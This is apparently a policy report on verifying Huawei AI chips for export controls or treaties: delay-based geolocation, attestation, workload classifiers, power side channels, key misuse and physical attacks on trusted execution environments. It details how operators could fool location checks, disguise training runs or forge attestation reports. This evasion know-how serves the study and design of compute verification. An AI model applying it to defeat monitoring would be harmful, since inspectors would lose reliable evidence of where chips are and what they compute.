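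The result is only an upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a fast reply shows that the chip is nearby. A slow reply shows very little, and one received in Tokyo would not show that the chip had left Japan. With several landmarks, each reply gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be inside all of them. A dishonest owner can only enlarge the circles.

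### Signing times, copied keys and relays

The 300 km figure is correct only if 5 ms is the shortest possible signing time. If the owner can make the chip sign in 1 ms, perhaps by raising its clock speed, the signal has 7 ms to travel and the chip could be 700 km away. The inspector can safely subtract only the shortest signing time any owner could achieve. Without a reliable figure, the inspector has to subtract nothing and accept the 800 km limit.

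Variation in signing time also makes the test less precise. Suppose chips take between 5 and 8 ms to sign, and a landmark is 50 km from a declared site. Replies from a chip at that site arrive after 5.5 to 8.5 ms, so the inspector has to accept anything up to 8.5 ms to avoid accusing honest owners. A chip that signs in 5 ms then has 3.5 ms left for travel and could pass the test from 350 km from the landmark. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for locating chips over mobile networks, gives the rule that each millisecond of slack lets an attacker hide about 100 km of fibre.

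The location error could be worse if the owner extracted the chip's key and installed it on a fast computer that signs in 0.1 ms. An inspector who subtracted 5 ms from an 8 ms reply would place the signer within 300 km, although it could be 790 km away. Even the 800 km limit would apply only to the computer, and the chip could be anywhere in the world. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by small physical differences in how it behaves, which an owner cannot copy as easily as a key. Their method recognised GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

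A host in Shenzhen that forwards the nonce to a chip in Beijing is easier to detect. The two cities are about 1,900 km apart, so the detour adds at least 19 ms in fibre, or nearly 13 ms by radio. Timing would therefore expose the forwarding, provided normal replies vary by much less than this.

### Why a full attestation report is too slow

Huawei's white paper and manuals do not give signing times for its attestation features. Measurements on other companies' hardware suggest that timing a complete attestation report would be useless for locating a chip. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor with an Nvidia H200 GPU, running the verifier on the same machine to eliminate network delays. Over 100 runs, attestation took an average of 1.16 seconds, with a standard deviation of 31 ms. At 100 km per millisecond, 31 ms corresponds to 3,100 km.

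That figure includes collecting and checking the evidence for both chips, and a signature alone would take much less time. A designer could also complete the slow steps before timing starts. The verifier would check a full report, agree on a temporary secret with the chip, and then send a nonce. The chip would use the secret to compute an HMAC of the nonce and send it back. An ordinary processor can compute the HMAC in microseconds. The temporary secret would need the same protection as the chip's permanent key.

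### Which component could sign?

An Atlas server with a Kunpeng host has up to four places where a reply could originate.

| Signer | Speed | Position | Path to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Usually tens to hundreds of milliseconds | On the host's board | Through Linux |
| Program in iTrustee | No published figure, but uses the host's processor cores | Host processor | Through Linux |
| Program in a cVM | No published figure, but uses the host's processor cores | Host processor | Through the host, or through a network card assigned to the cVM |
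| Ascend security module | No published figure | On the NPU | Through the NPU's firmware and the host |

The TPM is the worst candidate. Manufacturers design TPMs to be cheap and to protect keys, and their signing times are far too long and variable to subtract accurately from the measured round-trip time.

A program in iTrustee or a cVM could calculate an HMAC quickly. Switching into protected memory would probably add little delay, since signals between virtual processors took only a few microseconds in the virtCCA tests, equivalent to a few hundred metres in the distance estimate. Linux and the hypervisor would cause larger delays because they decide when the protected program runs and when its messages leave the server. An owner who used this control to delay a reply would only make the chip look farther away. But a busy honest server would also reply late, so the inspector would have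 to allow for some delay. A cVM with its own network card would avoid some of this variation.

Of the four, only the Ascend security module is on the chip that the inspector wants to locate. It would need firmware that answers a landmark's nonce, and the NPU would accept that firmware only if Huawei had signed it. Someone with an Atlas 350 card could start measuring response times by calling its attestation function several thousand times and recording the fastest and slowest replies. This would show how long a complete report takes under normal conditions, but not how quickly a determined owner could obtain just a signature.

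### From the host to the NPU

A reply from the TPM, iTrustee or a cVM locates only the host, so a server would still pass the test if an operator removed all its Ascend cards.

The host could instead act as a landmark for the NPUs. A distant landmark would time the cVM, and the cVM would time each NPU over PCIe. PCIe messages normally take microseconds, and each microsecond of slack allows for only 100 metres of fibre. If the cVM allowed 10 microseconds of slack, it could show that the NPU was within about a kilometre of the host. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes adding a secure processor to AI hardware, makes the same point about precision and notes that one secured device could serve as a landmark for another.

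Huawei documents no such exchange, and because CoDA does not authenticate devices, the NPU would first have to prove its identity. The cVM would also need a clock that the host could not slow down or pause. If the clock ran at half speed, a reply that took 20 microseconds would appear to take 10, and the NPU would seem to be half as far away.

### Laws and products in late 2026

Congress is close to requiring location checks for exported American chips. The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on the chips it covers. A later version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists on-site audits, certifications by American companies that keep control of their chips, and pings through a trusted landmark server as acceptable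 methods. Huizenga (2026), the bill's sponsor, offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June. The amendment begins by ordering an assessment of possible mechanisms.

On 3 December 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). His was the last approval needed, though Congress had not yet passed the package. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so a company might comply without timing any chips. According to *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, the text explicitly does not require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area.

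The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the technology is ready. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that it could meet them, Newsroom America reports.

In December 2025, Nvidia presented its fleet-monitoring software as optional. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it would require the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs. A program on the host sends data to Nvidia's cloud service, and the system uses communication delays to assess location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

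The check is weaker on older chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence offers signed attestation for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but only monitoring for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Without a signature, a delay measurement locates whatever computer sent the reply, which may not be the one containing the chip. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that the announcement gives neither a start date nor a list of the chips covered.

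Cost is a minor obstacle. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that firmware development would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Nvidia would need only a firmware update, because its chips already have the hardware for communication. Huawei could probably add a similar function to Ascend chips if the chips can sign a nonce, and it would need landmarks too.

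### Field tests and accuracy

Researchers have built a basic version of delay-based location for Nvidia's H100, and Alpay and Alpay have published detailed results from rented GPUs. In one test, they measured delays from a machine in Sofia to 30 landmarks around the world. The tightest limit these delays gave was that the machine was within 3,168 km of one landmark. The results ruled out nine false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik.

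They got much better results by sending signals to the machine from RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices. For a server with an Nvidia B200, 169 devices responded. One reported a delay that was impossibly short for its registered position, so they discarded it. Using the other 168, they placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest device recorded a round trip of 0.79 ms, which gives the 79 km limit in the table above. A server with an older V100 had no device that close, and they could place it only within 270 km.

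These tests located a network connection, not a GPU. In the B200 test, the host answered from an open network port without a signature from the accelerator. Alpay and Alpay also measured a physical fingerprint of each GPU and hashed it together with the network results, which they argue stops a provider from answering with a different machine. But the fingerprint was not part of the timed reply. One measurement of the B200's memory layout took about 2.5 seconds, long enough for a signal in fibre to circle the Earth more than ten times. A provider could therefore answer the network test from a nearby computer and measure the fingerprint on a GPU in another country.

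*5G CATS* measures delay over a mobile network, using an operator's cell as the landmark and a 5G service designed for very low latency. In simulation, this reduced the variation in delay to 2.60 ms and exposed every attempt to relay a reply over 300 km. That is consistent with the 100 km rule, by which 2.60 ms of variation could hide a relay of about 260 km. An attacker could also imitate the cell with their own radio, which the paper treats as a separate problem. A chip that misses a reply stops computing until it passes another round, but it keeps its keys. The penalty is mild because replies will sometimes be late even without a relay.

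Estimates of how accurate a working system could be differ by a factor of three. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, gives a median of about 60 miles (roughly 100 km). According to Voltgrid News, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best case at about 20 miles (32 km) and says the method cannot reliably tell nearby data centres apart. Either figure would usually be enough to identify the country, except close to a border.

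### Chips made and used in China

American export rules are meant to reveal whether a chip has reached China. Most Ascend chips are already there, so an inspector would learn almost nothing from confirming the country. A country-level check would be useful mainly for chips Huawei had sold abroad. An agreement that limited AI development in China would more likely list declared data centres and require each chip to stay in one of them. The inspector would then need to detect whether an operator had moved a chip across town.

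Landmarks in other countries could not provide this precision. Seoul is about 950 km from Beijing, so a round trip to a chip in Beijing would take 9.5 ms even by a perfectly direct route. A chip in Shanghai or Osaka could produce the same delay. More landmarks around China's borders would narrow the area, but it would still be hundreds of kilometres across.

Landmarks inside China could reduce the error to tens of kilometres, if the government allowed them and an inspector could trust them. That is still too coarse to confirm that a chip is at a declared site. Shenzhen stretches about 80 km from east to west, so an error of 32 km could leave many other data centres in the city as possible locations.

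To confirm that a chip was in a particular building, the inspector would need a landmark inside it. With 10 microseconds of slack, the landmark could show that the chip was within a kilometre, and with 1 microsecond, within 100 metres. Ordinary network switches and software could easily add more variation than this, so the landmark would need a short, dedicated connection and a chip that answered in hardware. The operator could also move the landmark together with the chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency uses cameras in tamper-indicating containers to watch nuclear material between visits. An inspectorate could seal a landmark to a building in a similar way.

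China might object to revealing where its chips are, even to an inspectorate. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how a chip could contact the landmarks without identifying itself, calculate its own position, and sign only a statement that it is in a permitted area. An Ascend chip would need trusted firmware to do this, because the inspector would never see the measurements.

Timing also cannot locate a chip that is switched off or in a crate. Avellar and Grunewald suggest other checks, such as requiring owners to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. Meeting the deadline could show that a chip was still in the country, but a Chinese operator could bring it from an undeclared site in that time. Inspectors can locate chips more precisely by visiting data centres, though an owner can stage what they see. In a 2026 case, US prosecutors alleged that smugglers filled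 a facility with non-working replicas of servers and put serial-number stickers on them. If Ascend cards have certified keys, an inspector on site could guard against this by moving a card into their own test computer and having it sign a nonce. A replica could not produce the signature itself, and if the test computer had no outside connection, it could not get one from a genuine chip in another city.

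## Could the hardware report what the chip is computing?

An inspector who had confirmed a chip's identity and location would still not know whether it was answering customers' questions or training a new model. Huawei documents no signed report that would give an outside party this information. It describes features that check software, models or tasks for the customer using the chip, and its management tools display how busy the chip is.

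"Workload" can mean four different things, and evidence about one of them may reveal little about the others.

| Meaning | Closest Huawei feature | What it could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Software loaded | NPU application measurement | Key files match approved versions |
| Model loaded | Attestation of "loaded model versions" | A protected environment loaded a particular model file |
| Operations executed | Task checks in the Ascend-CC prototype | The tasks matched a list from the model's owner |
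| Total computing | Utilisation and power readings | Nothing, if the owner could have altered them |

### Software and models

NPU application measurement could show that a chip runs approved versions of its key files, but it would not identify the model. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, can train or run almost any model, and its hash does not change with the model.

The hardware could identify a model by hashing its weights. A single hash can represent all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, which take up about 140 GB at two bytes each. But an owner can completely change the hash by changing one weight very slightly, and the model will behave the same. An inspector could therefore use hashes to confirm that a chip runs one of a few approved models, but not to search for a forbidden one. Training also changes the weights at every step, so a hash would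 identify only a copy saved at one moment.

Huawei says its confidential computing nodes can attest "loaded model versions", which would help customers such as banks with compliance and audits. Its example uses a confidential virtual machine on a Kunpeng processor, and the attestation would cover the file that the virtual machine loaded. The verifier would have to trust the software inside the virtual machine to send only that model to the NPU.

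PMCC, Huawei's method of disguising weights, would complicate the check. The disguise depends on secret values tied to one NPU, so the same model would have a different hash on every chip. The hash would also change whenever the owner replaced those values.

### Tasks and operations

An Ascend chip already handles its work as a list of tasks. According to Dhar and colleagues, the task scheduler moves each finished task to a completion queue.

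Ascend-CC checks the tasks on behalf of the model's owner, but the chip does not report what it ran to any third party. An inspector needs a record of the completed tasks, whether or not anyone approved them in advance.

The scheduler's firmware could keep such a record by adding up the operations in each completed task, if it had the sizes of the matrices. Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix takes about 2*mkn* operations, so multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows takes about 137 billion. An owner could try to evade this count with a custom operator (the program that a task runs) that did more work than described. To prevent this, the firmware would have to accept only operators with known hashes, or count the clock cycles in which the AI cores were active. Multiplying those cycles by the most operations a core can do per cycle gives an upper limit on the number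 of operations.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls this kind of metering "compute accounting" and distinguishes it from classifying a workload or verifying its details. Huawei documents no such signed count, though the Ascend-CC prototype suggests that new firmware could add one.

### Readings from the management tools

Huawei's npu-smi tool and DCMI library also report utilisation, memory, temperature and power. These readings reach the administrator through the driver and are unsigned, so an owner could replace the readings from a month of training with those from a month of light use, just as he could report false serial numbers.

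Even accurate utilisation readings would not show how many operations the chip performed. Engineers often use model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the useful arithmetic a model needs per second divided by the chip's theoretical maximum. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that ordinary GPU utilisation may stay high while MFU falls, because the chip is waiting for data from memory.

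Simple readings are much better at distinguishing training from other work. During training, a model calculates an answer in a forward pass, then works out how to change its weights in a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation. Inference, which means running a finished model, needs only the forward pass. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, and used the readings to build a classifier, a program that sorts workloads into categories.

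Over five rounds, the researchers invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to catch them. In the last round, they designed disguises with full knowledge of the previous classifier. One disguise placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so training filled less than half of each.

Rahman and Tajdari say that their results hold only if the owner cannot falsify the readings. They call for a protected path from the counters to the monitoring program, a hardware-backed signature that covers a nonce, and secure boot of the monitoring software. Huawei says its NPUs support secure boot, but it does not document a protected path for these readings or a signature on them.

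In its white paper, Huawei also describes "hardware-based computing threat awareness", which detects cryptocurrency mining and ransomware. This feature classifies workloads, though it serves the machine's owner. Huawei could probably build a similar detector for model training.

### Measuring the chip from outside

An inspector could measure a chip's electricity use instead of relying on the owner's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Training was recognizable mainly by a brief dip in power when the system updated the weights.

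They also tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The hardest to detect involved training only a small set of added weights and running inference between updates. Adding a rule that checked for the dip greatly improved detection.

A classifier trained on known ways of disguising a workload may miss a new one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the work an operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200 running a small model, this method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

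The method depends on a reference recording that contains only declared work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all training in one test where training and inference shared the GPU. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so an inspector would have had no warning that it had failed.

A meter on a building's power supply would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to test whether such a meter could detect AI training. Chips in a large training run typically calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. An operator can blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step. In small-scale training, varying it enough to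 evade detection took 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

| Experiment | Signal | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from the GPU | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one GPU | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current, compared with declared work | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | Same, if the reference is sound |
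| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data-centre power | At least 96% of training detected | As little as 27% in five minutes, but at least 87% over a day |

None of these experiments used an Ascend chip, and the building-level method might work less well on Huawei's newer clusters. In the simulation, the low-power phase takes up 20 to 45 per cent of each cycle. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei and Zhejiang University, reports that one major type of communication took only 2.9 per cent of each training step on 768 Ascend chips. Other communication adds to this, but if the low-power phase is still shorter than in the simulation, the rhythm would probably be fainter.

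### Which chips work together

Readings from single chips do not show whether 8,000 chips are training one large model or 8,000 small ones. The trusted groups in Unisec, Huawei's proposed encryption system for clusters, could help tell these cases apart.

Some component has to check each chip before giving it the group's master key. That component could sign a record of each chip's certified identity and when it joined and left the group. An inspector could then learn, for example, that 8,192 particular chips had belonged to one group for 25 days. Huawei does not describe such a record.

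The record would have to be made when chips join, because the encrypted traffic would not identify them. The members share a master key, so a correctly encrypted message could have come from any of them. Unisec also avoids storing much connection information on the chips, which would leave little to examine later.

Group membership would show that chips could exchange protected data, but not what they exchanged. An operator could put every chip in one permanent group, and the record would no longer distinguish between jobs. The operator could also split a job between several groups and pass data between them over an ordinary connection. To prevent this, the NPUs would have to refuse traffic from outside their group, and Huawei does not say that they would.

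An inspector could also try to recognise training from the pattern of network traffic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* lists communication patterns among the signs of very large training runs, along with the number of chips and their steady use near maximum speed. But Huawei's PHYSec encrypts the entire stream of bits on a network link, which hides the length and frequency of messages. An inspector who tapped a protected cable would learn little, so a signed group record would become more important.

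### A 70-billion-parameter training run

Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. The total is

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

If a chip can do *P* operations per second and achieves a fraction *u* of that speed, the number of chip-days is

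*D* = 6.3 × 10²⁴ / (*P* × *u* × 86,400).

The Ascend 950 has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The older 910C is also relevant because Huawei says more than 1,000 large 910C systems are in use, as TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports. Sun and colleagues use a peak of about 353 × 10¹² operations per second for each of the two chips on a 910C card.

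Huawei says its UnifiedBus interconnect raises MFU in clusters of 100,000 cards from 20 to 35 per cent (reported by 李, 2026, in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). The table uses both values.

| Chip | Chip-days at 20% | Chip-days at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 910C generation, each of two chips per card | 1,030,000 | 590,000 |
| Ascend 950, 8-bit numbers | 365,000 | 208,000 |

The full version of Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD has 8,192 cards, according to 董 (2026) in *华为全联接大会*. At 35 per cent utilisation, it would finish the run in about 25 days, while the 1,024-card version would need about 203. Training with 16-bit numbers would take longer.

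Readings from any single chip would not reveal this run. Each of the 8,192 chips would show 25 days of heavy use, but so would a chip that served a popular chatbot. The inspector would need to establish which chips were training, which of them worked together, and how much they computed in total.

A small sample could establish that training was taking place. If a data centre had 100,000 chips and the run used 8,192 of them, a random sample of 50 would include at least one with a probability of

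1 − (1 − 0.08192)⁵⁰ ≈ 98.6%.

The sample would include about four chips from the run on average. If the classifier recognised one of them, a signed group record could identify the other 8,191, and the inspector could add up their signed operation counts.

Ruling out such a run would require reports from nearly every chip. At 35 per cent utilisation, about 570 unmonitored Ascend 950s could complete it in a year. At their theoretical peak, about 200 would be enough, so a cautious inspector could leave no more than that many unaccounted for. These numbers will fall as chips improve. Huawei plans to have the Ascend 960DT, with twice the 8-bit speed, ready in early 2027.

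An inspector who knew a model's size and the number of tokens could still miscalculate the total computation. Sun and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 505 billion parameters at 421,000 tokens per second on 768 chips. Such a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Putting all 505 billion into the formula gives an impossible speed, 4.7 times the chips' combined peak. Counting operations on the chip would avoid this error.

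### Could a power meter count operations?

Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies, so it is hard to use a power meter in place of a counter on the chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured a range from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation on an Nvidia A100, depending mainly on the number format. An operator could run declared work at low energy per operation, let the inspector assume it used more, and use the difference to power hidden work.

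They calculate β, the most hidden work a power reading cannot exclude, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the declared number format:

β = min[*h*(*r*₁ − *r*₀)/*c* + *b*, *g*(1 − *h*)].

Here *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The values *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and *c* is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The term *b* allows for uncertainty about idle power, and *g* is the speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones. The first expression limits hidden work by the available energy, and the second by the time left on the machine.

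For declared 16-bit work and hidden 8-bit work on the A100, *r*₁ is 2.19, *r*₀ is 1.10, *c* is 0.51 and *g* is 2. The worst case occurs when declared work uses 42 per cent of capacity, which gives β = 1.16. Hidden 8-bit operations could then exceed the machine's entire 16-bit capacity without the power reading ruling them out. The 1.16 figure is a cautious upper limit, but the researchers also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 on the same scale.

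β falls to 0.059 under the strictest additional conditions, which include re-running the declared work at a known clock speed and voltage. That could still be too high for a large cluster. At peak speed, 8,192 Ascend 950s could do about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If the same β applied to them, an inspector could not rule out 1.5 × 10²⁵ hidden operations, more than twice the total for the 70-billion-parameter run.

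### Three ways to hide a run

An operator could use an approved program to run an undeclared model, for example by declaring a chatbot that uses vLLM and then loading different weights. The software hashes would still match, and the power use and operation count could look normal. A signed hash of the weights would expose the change, provided the approved program had no other way to load a model. If the operator used the approved program for training instead, a classifier might detect the training from the chip's activity.

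The company could also split its 70-billion-parameter run equally between four sites, which would each do about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If an agreement required companies to declare any run above 2 × 10²⁴ operations, each site would appear to be below the limit. Rahman and Tajdari note that detecting this tactic depends on each site's ability to classify its own workloads reliably. An inspector would then have to establish that the four sites' workloads were parts of the same run.

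Sites sharing a training run would have to exchange weights or updates at some point, so matching hashes of exported and imported files could reveal the link. The operator could avoid a match by altering the files slightly in transit. A limit on a company's total training across all sites would be easier to check than a limit on each run, because the inspector would only have to add up the counts.

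Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. A language model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the system adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Generating the answers is ordinary inference, and the operator can assign it to separate chips. If 7,000 of 8,192 chips generated answers and the rest updated the weights, an accurate classifier would label only 15 per cent of the chips as training.

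A Unisec group record could show that both sets of chips belonged to one job. Repeated changes to the weights on the answering chips would be another sign. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. A limit on total operations would not depend on this distinction, but it would also restrict companies just for having many users.

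### Reporting a summary without the content

Confidential computing is meant to hide the workload from everyone except the customer, so any trustworthy summary of it would have to come from inside the NPU. The operation count would have to survive restarts and the clearing of memory between users' jobs. Otherwise, an owner could erase it by switching the chip off.

A summary might contain the chip's identity, the period covered, the approximate number of operations, the type of work, the group number and the inspector's nonce. It would not need to include weights, prompts or training data. In the example run, each of the 8,192 chips would report about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations over 25 days.

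Even these figures could reveal trade secrets. A list of matrix sizes would expose much of a model's design, and a competitor who knew how many tokens the model had processed could work out its size from a precise operation count. Rounding the counts and reporting them once a month would reduce the risk. Approved software inside the TEE could also add up the counts and sign only a statement that the total was below a limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* similarly suggests that customers could use confidential computing to prove particular facts about a workload without handing over code or data.

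Huawei says its Celia assistant's cloud tasks come with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. It also says PMCC can keep "minimal audit records" of how it protects a model. Huawei presents both as protections for customers and does not describe using either to report an operation count.

Adding a summary would change what Huawei promises its customers. A bank that verifies an NPU before sending its data would see a new firmware measurement and would need to know what the new function disclosed. Huawei could publish the function's source code and the summary's format so the bank could check that its prompts and weights stayed on the chip.

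## Whether an outside party could rely on the reports

Huawei designed its security features for a customer who distrusts the people running a server. A foreign government or treaty body would distrust the server's owner, and perhaps Huawei and the Chinese state as well. Some guarantees that are good enough for the customer fail if the owner, Huawei or the state tries to defeat them.

AMD's confidential virtual machines are meant to protect a customer's data from the cloud company's software, but this protection depends on the company's technicians not opening the running server and attacking the chips (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). An inspector who suspects the owner cannot assume that they won't, though researchers who work on attesting AI models often do. *PAL*M* (2026), for example, trusts Intel's and Nvidia's hardware and does not cover an operator who physically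 swaps GPUs.

A customer can also respond to a bad report by withholding its data. An inspector has nothing to withhold and can only refer the matter to whoever enforces the agreement.

The reliability of the reports also depends on the owner's resources. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects companies to attack mostly software, while states can open and probe individual chips. Probing thousands of chips would be impractical even for a state, so the paper considers the more serious threat to be a backdoor added during design or manufacture. Because Huawei designs the Ascend chips, China would not need to infiltrate a foreign supplier to add one.

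### A regulator, a customer and a rival state

If a Chinese regulator suspected a cloud company in Shanghai of under-reporting its AI training, the regulator could order Huawei to hand over source code and production records, and could punish the cloud company for missing reports. The main remaining risk would be that the cloud company tampers with its own hardware.

A bank in Malaysia that rents Ascend chips from a local provider is closer to the customer Huawei had in mind. The bank has no power over Huawei, but Huawei wants its business and has little to gain from helping the provider steal the bank's data. A signed report could therefore protect the bank from the provider's administrators. It would not reassure a bank that feared the Chinese state, which might compel Huawei to sign a false report.

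A rival state has to assume that the owner, Huawei and the Chinese government may cooperate to falsify reports. Even then, a signed nonce shows that someone with the key answered recently, a fast reply shows that the signer was nearby, and two reports under one key reveal double counting. None of this proves that the key is inside an Ascend chip. A false report would at least be a record signed by Huawei, which a later inspection or a defector could contradict.

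| Premise | Chinese regulator | Customer abroad | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei certifies only real chips | Can audit the factory | Relies on Huawei's commercial interest | Needs independent evidence |
| Signed firmware does what Huawei says | Can demand the source code | Relies on Huawei and its certificates | Needs the source code and a way to match it to the chip |
| The owner cannot switch reporting off | Can punish silence | Can withhold its data | Depends on the agreement |
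| Possession of the chip does not reveal its keys | Untested | Relies on the provider's physical security | Untested, and the owner has most reason to try |

### If Huawei misused its keys

A false certificate could defeat identity, location and workload reports together. Huawei could generate eight key pairs on an ordinary computer and certify them as belonging to eight Ascend chips. If the operator put that computer in a declared data centre, it would answer nonces correctly, pass a timing test and report almost no computation. Meanwhile, eight real chips that Huawei had never registered could train a model elsewhere.

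An inspector could catch this by visiting and having the physical cards sign. Outside production records could also help. According to CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. TSMC's records might give an independent count of those chips, but not of chips made in China.

Genuine chips could also run firmware that produces false reports. Huawei could sign a reporting function that halved its operation count after receiving a secret command. Every report would still contain the approved hash because, as Asad and colleagues put it, a measurement is "identity, not behavior". The earliest firmware is harder to check because it takes part in measuring itself. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors may have to directly read the memory that stores it, since malicious firmware could hide its own changes.

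Even an honest manufacturer can lose control of its keys. Asad and colleagues describe how researchers combined firmware flaws to extract the secret behind attestation keys on AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, which let them forge reports. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Huawei's products have had flaws too, including some that researchers found in the TrustZone software on its phones.

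### Silence and missing reports

No cryptographic method can make an owner keep a chip switched on and connected, or install an update.

If a chip numbered its reports, an inspector could tell when some were missing. An owner whose reports arrived numbered 41, 42 and 45 would have to explain the missing two. Baker and colleagues propose storing such a count where nobody can lower it, and adding a counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. Huawei's boot firmware already uses a one-way counter to block old versions, but each step permanently uses up some of the memory, so a counter for frequent reports would need a different kind of storage.

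An agreement could also discourage owners from blocking reports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to power off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Inspectors or other approved methods would then confirm that the chips stay off. An owner who blocked reports would lose the use of any chips the inspectors knew about.

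### Physical attacks on comparable systems

Attacking a server's memory is much cheaper than many people had assumed. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a memory module and the server and records the traffic. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. The Hacker News (2025) reported that two other attacks had appeared weeks before.

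The device read only encrypted data. But these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address the same way, which leaves patterns an attacker can use to work out secrets. The researchers extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server and could then sign false reports for Intel's confidential virtual machines. On a recent AMD system, they recovered signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine.

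Researchers defeated an Nvidia GPU's protection without breaking into the GPU itself. They used a forged Intel report to present a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, then ran the work without protection. An Ascend card would face the same risk if its report were not securely tied to the host's.

Intel and AMD say that their products do not protect against such attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the encryption with a software update. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

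No physical attack on a Kunpeng or Ascend chip appears to have been published. This is weak evidence that the chips are secure, because no independent tester appears to have attempted one.

A Kunpeng server's exposure would depend on where it keeps its keys. virtCCA's platform key stays inside the root of trust, so watching the memory should not reveal it. The key that signs reports for individual virtual machines may be easier to reach if the monitor keeps it in main memory. Huawei encrypts that memory in its virtCCA product but does not say whether repeated data produces repeated patterns in the encrypted memory.

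The Ascend 910A has two advantages. Dhar and colleagues describe its memory as HBM, which manufacturers build into the same package as the processor, so there is no removable module to put a recording device behind. The chip also has a hardware security module. Security experts told Baker and colleagues that a dedicated security area of this kind improves protection, and that leading AI chips such as Nvidia's lack one.

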